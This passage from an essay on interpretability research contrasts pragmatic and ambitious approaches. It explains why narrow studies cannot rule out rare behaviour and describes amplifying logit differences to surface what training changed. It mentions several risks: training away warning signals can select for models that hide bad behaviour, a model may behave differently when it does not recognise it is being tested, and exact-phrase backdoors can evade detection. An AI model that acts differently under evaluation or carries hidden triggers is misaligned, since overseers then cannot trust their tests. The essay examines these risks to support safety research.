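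Another commenter made a stronger case for ambition. Many pragmatic methods find a warning signal inside the model, and developers then train or select models until the signal disappears. This favours models whose bad behaviour no longer produces the signal. A developer who understood the cause of the bad behaviour could correct it and would depend less on the signal remaining reliable.

The other critics mostly object to how the pragmatic approach measures success. According to *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, judging work by its results on chosen safety tasks displaces attempts to understand models. A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that nobody can plan important discoveries by working backwards from their uses. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study anyway,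 because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. This inference seems hasty, since people designed the training procedure and not the algorithms it produced. But researchers can inspect every number in a network and repeat any experiment exactly, which no biologist can do with a cell.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a position between the two camps and credits the pragmatic one with tying research to actual behaviour and data. On input-independent description, the camps disagree mainly about timing. Neither has such a description of a large model, and the DeepMind team doubts that one will arrive soon enough to matter.

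### Finding a behaviour and ruling it out

Whether a narrow study is enough depends on what somebody wants to conclude from it. One clear case is enough to show that a model sometimes misbehaves, even if the explanation doesn't hold on other inputs. A narrow study can also support an edit that fixes a known fault, provided somebody tests the edited model on the text it will receive. A claim that a model never does something needs more than a narrow study, because a single untested prompt could refute it. For example, the 0% rate in the first results for Sonnet 4.5 was correct for those tests but wrong as a guide to how the model would behave when it didn't recognise that it was being tested.

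A mathematician commenting on Gao's post asked whether small domains, each with its own explanation, could cover all the relevant data without yielding a global explanation. This seems possible, because even with a rule for choosing an explanation for each prompt, some prompts would belong to two domains. For example, a request for help with a poison could be phrased as an arithmetic problem about doses. Even if we had a circuit for addition and a circuit for refusal, each correct on its own data, we couldn't determine from them what the model does when both are active.

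Rare behaviour is even harder to detect by testing. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in a million answers. A test of 100,000 independent answers has about a 90% chance of missing it, and a test needs about three million answers for a 95% chance of finding it at least once. These figures also assume that the test prompts resemble those of real users, so they don't cover attackers, whose prompts are different.

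Goodfire, an interpretability company, has a way to make such behaviour appear more often that uses no circuits. The method compares a model's logits before and after some stage of training and exaggerates the difference:

$$logits_{amplified} = logits_{after} + \alpha\,(logits_{after} - logits_{before})$$

Suppose training raised the odds of an unwanted next token from one in ten million to one in a million. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so the change in logits corresponds to multiplying the odds by ten. With $\alpha = 4$, the amplified model applies that factor four more times, which raises the odds to about one in a hundred. A few hundred samples would then probably be enough to find the token.

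Amplifying the difference between a model's logits before and after training is a good way to discover what training changed, but finding nothing unwanted doesn't prove that the model is safe. If an unwanted token was equally likely before and after training, there is no difference to amplify. A backdoor that responds only to an exact phrase may also leave the logits unchanged on every prompt without that phrase. A narrow circuit study has the same difficulty, because researchers don't know which domain to study until someone finds the phrase. After that, they can trace what it does inside the model.
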